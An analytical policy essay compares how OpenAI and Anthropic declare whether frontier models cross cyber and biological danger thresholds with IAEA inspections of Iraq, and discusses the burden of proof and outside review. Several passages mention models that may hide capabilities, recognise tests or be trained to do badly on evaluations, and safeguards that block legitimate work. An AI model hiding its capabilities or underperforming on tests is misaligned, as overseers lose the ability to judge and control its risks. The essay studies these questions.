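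The difference between a negative finding and "cannot rule out" could be small. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, but on the test OpenAI associated with that skill it scored 87 per cent, compared with 90 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI considered other evidence too, and any sharp threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike. But if the two were about equally capable, the finding on GPT-5.2-Codex deserved less confidence than its wording suggested.

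A negative finding can also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not reach High in cybersecurity, but warned that it expected models to do so soon. OpenAI applied the High safeguards within about three months.

When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex, he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). He left out the qualification in the system card, which treated the model as High only because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level. People had also dropped qualifications from the IAEA's findings, though usually in ways that made the findings sound more reassuring.

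OpenAI's next threshold in cybersecurity is "Critical". A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. Its evidence was a few days of strong test results and the opinions of experts. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to tighten security, monitor the model's reasoning for risky actions, and pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

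By 18 August, OpenAI had changed its wording to say that Astra "may meet" the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra "meets" the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had evidence of a different kind. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other assessments it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

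These successes prove that the model can do such things. The designation still needed some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system.

Once the safeguards apply, the developer has to prove that they work well enough. OpenAI released Astra because it believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a control argument. It cited a test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions. OpenAI relies on monitoring and other checks to stop attackers who get past the refusals, so it also has to show that few serious attacks evade all the safeguards at once.

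### A finding of "not CB-2"

By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2 capabilities". The CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones.

It gave two reasons: Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic thought these weaknesses would limit how far the model could replace scarce human experts.

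The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the finding for Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. In June, it had said the same judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models.

Comparing a model with an earlier one is a sensible way to save work, but it does not make the original finding more certain. It can also hide gradual progress if each model is only slightly better than the last and inherits its rating. OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's second reason is better protection against it, because a weakness that would stop a weapons project supports a negative finding whatever the previous model could do.

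Such a weakness may not last. The blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic attributed that model's limits in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer tasks. Both sound like faults that better instructions or a supervising program might reduce. He accepted that a model about as capable as its predecessor should get the same rating, but objected that Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, leaving the company to go "on vibes".

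In an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Experts can notice things an automated test would miss, but they can make far fewer attempts.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. A judgement "with some uncertainty" that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2 sounds like a lower standard of proof. The practical difference may be small in this case, since Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as its other recent models.

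Its finding on cyberattacks will sound familiar to readers of IAEA reports. Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

### Should developers have to prove a negative?

The developer can test its model far more thoroughly than outsiders, who usually get only the access the developer grants. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would have a reason to test it badly.

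If a developer wrongly declares a model harmless, the victims of an attack suffer most of the damage, rather than the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. A developer who initially puts that chance at 50 per cent would need tests with a 98 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous capability before a clean result could justify leaving the safeguards off. If the model resembles others known to be dangerous, and the developer starts at 80 per cent, the tests would need a 99.5 per cent chance.

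Few tests of AI models can claim anything like that, so critics can reasonably object that the developer faces a demand it cannot meet. Anthropic's experience supports them. The company wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also left the answer unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

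A developer can answer much of this objection by specifying in advance the attacker, the harm, the tests, the pass marks and how much later improvement it will allow for. OpenAI's three cyber tests came close to this. A model could avoid the High rating by failing one of them, so nobody had to prove that it could never help any attacker.

Richard Butler's objection to giving Iraq a finite list also applies here, because a developer could train its model to do badly on the listed tests or leave out tests it expects to produce unfavourable results. But the developer can publish the standard and keep the questions secret. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio for this kind of testing. An outside body could also choose some of the tests.

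The standard also has to stay the same. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but readers who compare a model's rating with an older one need to know whether the model would also have fallen short of the old threshold. Some standards were never complete. In May 2025 Anthropic ruled out the need for its next safety level, ASL-4, for Opus 4, and nine months later it described that level and those above it as "largely undefined". A company can decide that a model lacks a capability before working out the matching safeguards, but outsiders then cannot see which safeguards the decision allowed it to forgo.

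Precaution can also block harmless work. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. These errors also affect other people, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

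The rule can accommodate these costs if the response is proportionate to the doubt. In the example above, safeguards ten times as costly would be worthwhile only if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 1 in 6. Developers can also lower the cost by giving verified users wider access. Anthropic has verification programmes for security professionals and biologists, and OpenAI gives selected testers Astra's advanced cyber functions. Such programmes help established laboratories more than students or small companies, who may find it harder to show they are trustworthy.

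On balance, the developer should bear the burden of proof when failing to meet it leads to a safeguard that the developer can adjust or remove. A company may adopt such a safeguard because it cannot rule out a danger, but doubt alone is a weaker reason to force other companies to act, since they will want evidence that the danger exists. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

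### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

Iraq could not escape its burden of proof by accepting restrictions, since it was already under sanctions and inspections. A developer that cannot prove its model harmless can still comply by treating the model as dangerous and releasing it with safeguards.

Inspectors in Iraq could also concentrate on weapon-usable material, but no AI capability depends on a substance that testers can weigh. The nearest equivalent may be the "rare expert talent" that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. But expertise covers many skills, and testers are trying to find out whether the model can supply it. In this respect, a claim about an AI model resembles the claims about Iraq's anthrax more than those about its uranium.

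Unlike a sealed stock of uranium, whose enrichment stays the same, an unaltered AI model can become more capable when someone writes better software to run it. Astra's scores with two different harnesses show how large this effect can be. A finding about a model can therefore go out of date even if the developer has kept perfect control of the model. If thieves copy the model or its developer publishes it, nobody can recall it after discovering what it can do.

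Unlike uranium, the model may also hide what it can do. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that they might be stronger than it believed and that the models might recognise tests more often than it thought. Inspectors could check what Iraq's scientists said against equipment and purchase records. Testers can examine a model's written reasoning and internal workings, but these are harder to interpret than those records.

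Finally, Iraq wrote its own declaration but had to submit it to an agency that answered to other governments. An AI developer often writes the declaration, designs the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group and the company's leaders reviewed the results that kept earlier models below the High threshold. These reviewers may well be careful, but a lower rating lets the company release its product sooner and with fewer restrictions.

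### Who checks the developer?

Outside testers already do some of this work. METR's tests supported Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers. METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic cites outside testing for its conclusion about AI research but not for its conclusion that the model is not CB-2. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

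Anthropic's commitment to outside review is limited. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, describes itself as a voluntary framework. Since February the policy has required outside experts to review the company's risk reports "in certain circumstances", and Anthropic said then that its current models did not yet require this. The company appoints the reviewers, who must be free of major conflicts of interest, and gives them the report with few or no deletions. They can publicly criticise its reasoning. But someone reading a report can find a bad argument more easily than a capability that the tests missed. To find a missed capability, reviewers would need access to the model.

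Claims about safeguards have the same problem. According to a review of OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, the company's High security standard was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

Laws mostly require developers to explain how they manage risk. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act among measures that require developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A published framework lets outsiders hold a company to its own standard, but they still have to trust the company's account of the results. The EU code also asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a model is about as safe as one already assessed.

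In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. This would be the closest thing yet to the IAEA's resident inspectors. The arrangement's value will depend on whether the evaluators can choose their own tests, see tests that went badly, and publish conclusions the company dislikes.

### What the claim should say

The advice on wording from Iraq carries over despite these differences. A developer should say which capability it tested for, in whose hands and on what date, what its tests would probably have caught, and when the finding lapses. For an imaginary model, a claim might read:

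> Between 1 and 28 February we tested this model's ability to help a non-expert break into the control system of a power station. Two outside teams retrained it and used the best tools they could find. It failed in all 300 attempts at 60 simulated attacks, completing 4 of 20 steps on average. We also gave the teams ten models that we had trained to hide this ability, and they found it in nine. We could have missed an attack of a kind we did not simulate. This finding expires on 31 August, or earlier if new tools raise the average above 8 steps.

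The ten disguised models test the method, as the IAEA's test flights tested its radiation sensors. With so few models, nine detections out of ten could still mean a true detection rate as low as about 55 per cent. A model that had learned by itself to hide the ability might also be harder to expose than one trained to hide it. Even so, a reader could combine the result with her own starting estimate, which she cannot do with "no indication".

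In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic named the threshold, dated the finding and pointed to weaknesses the model still had, but gave no detection rate or expiry date. An expiry date would be easy to add, at least as a promise to test again after a certain time or after a large improvement in attackers' tools.

A developer has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the routes it did not test. Anthropic withheld the specific biological threats it had prioritised in 2025 for that reason. A developer could instead give such details to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's opinion of whether the gaps matter. Readers would then have to decide how far to trust the evaluator.
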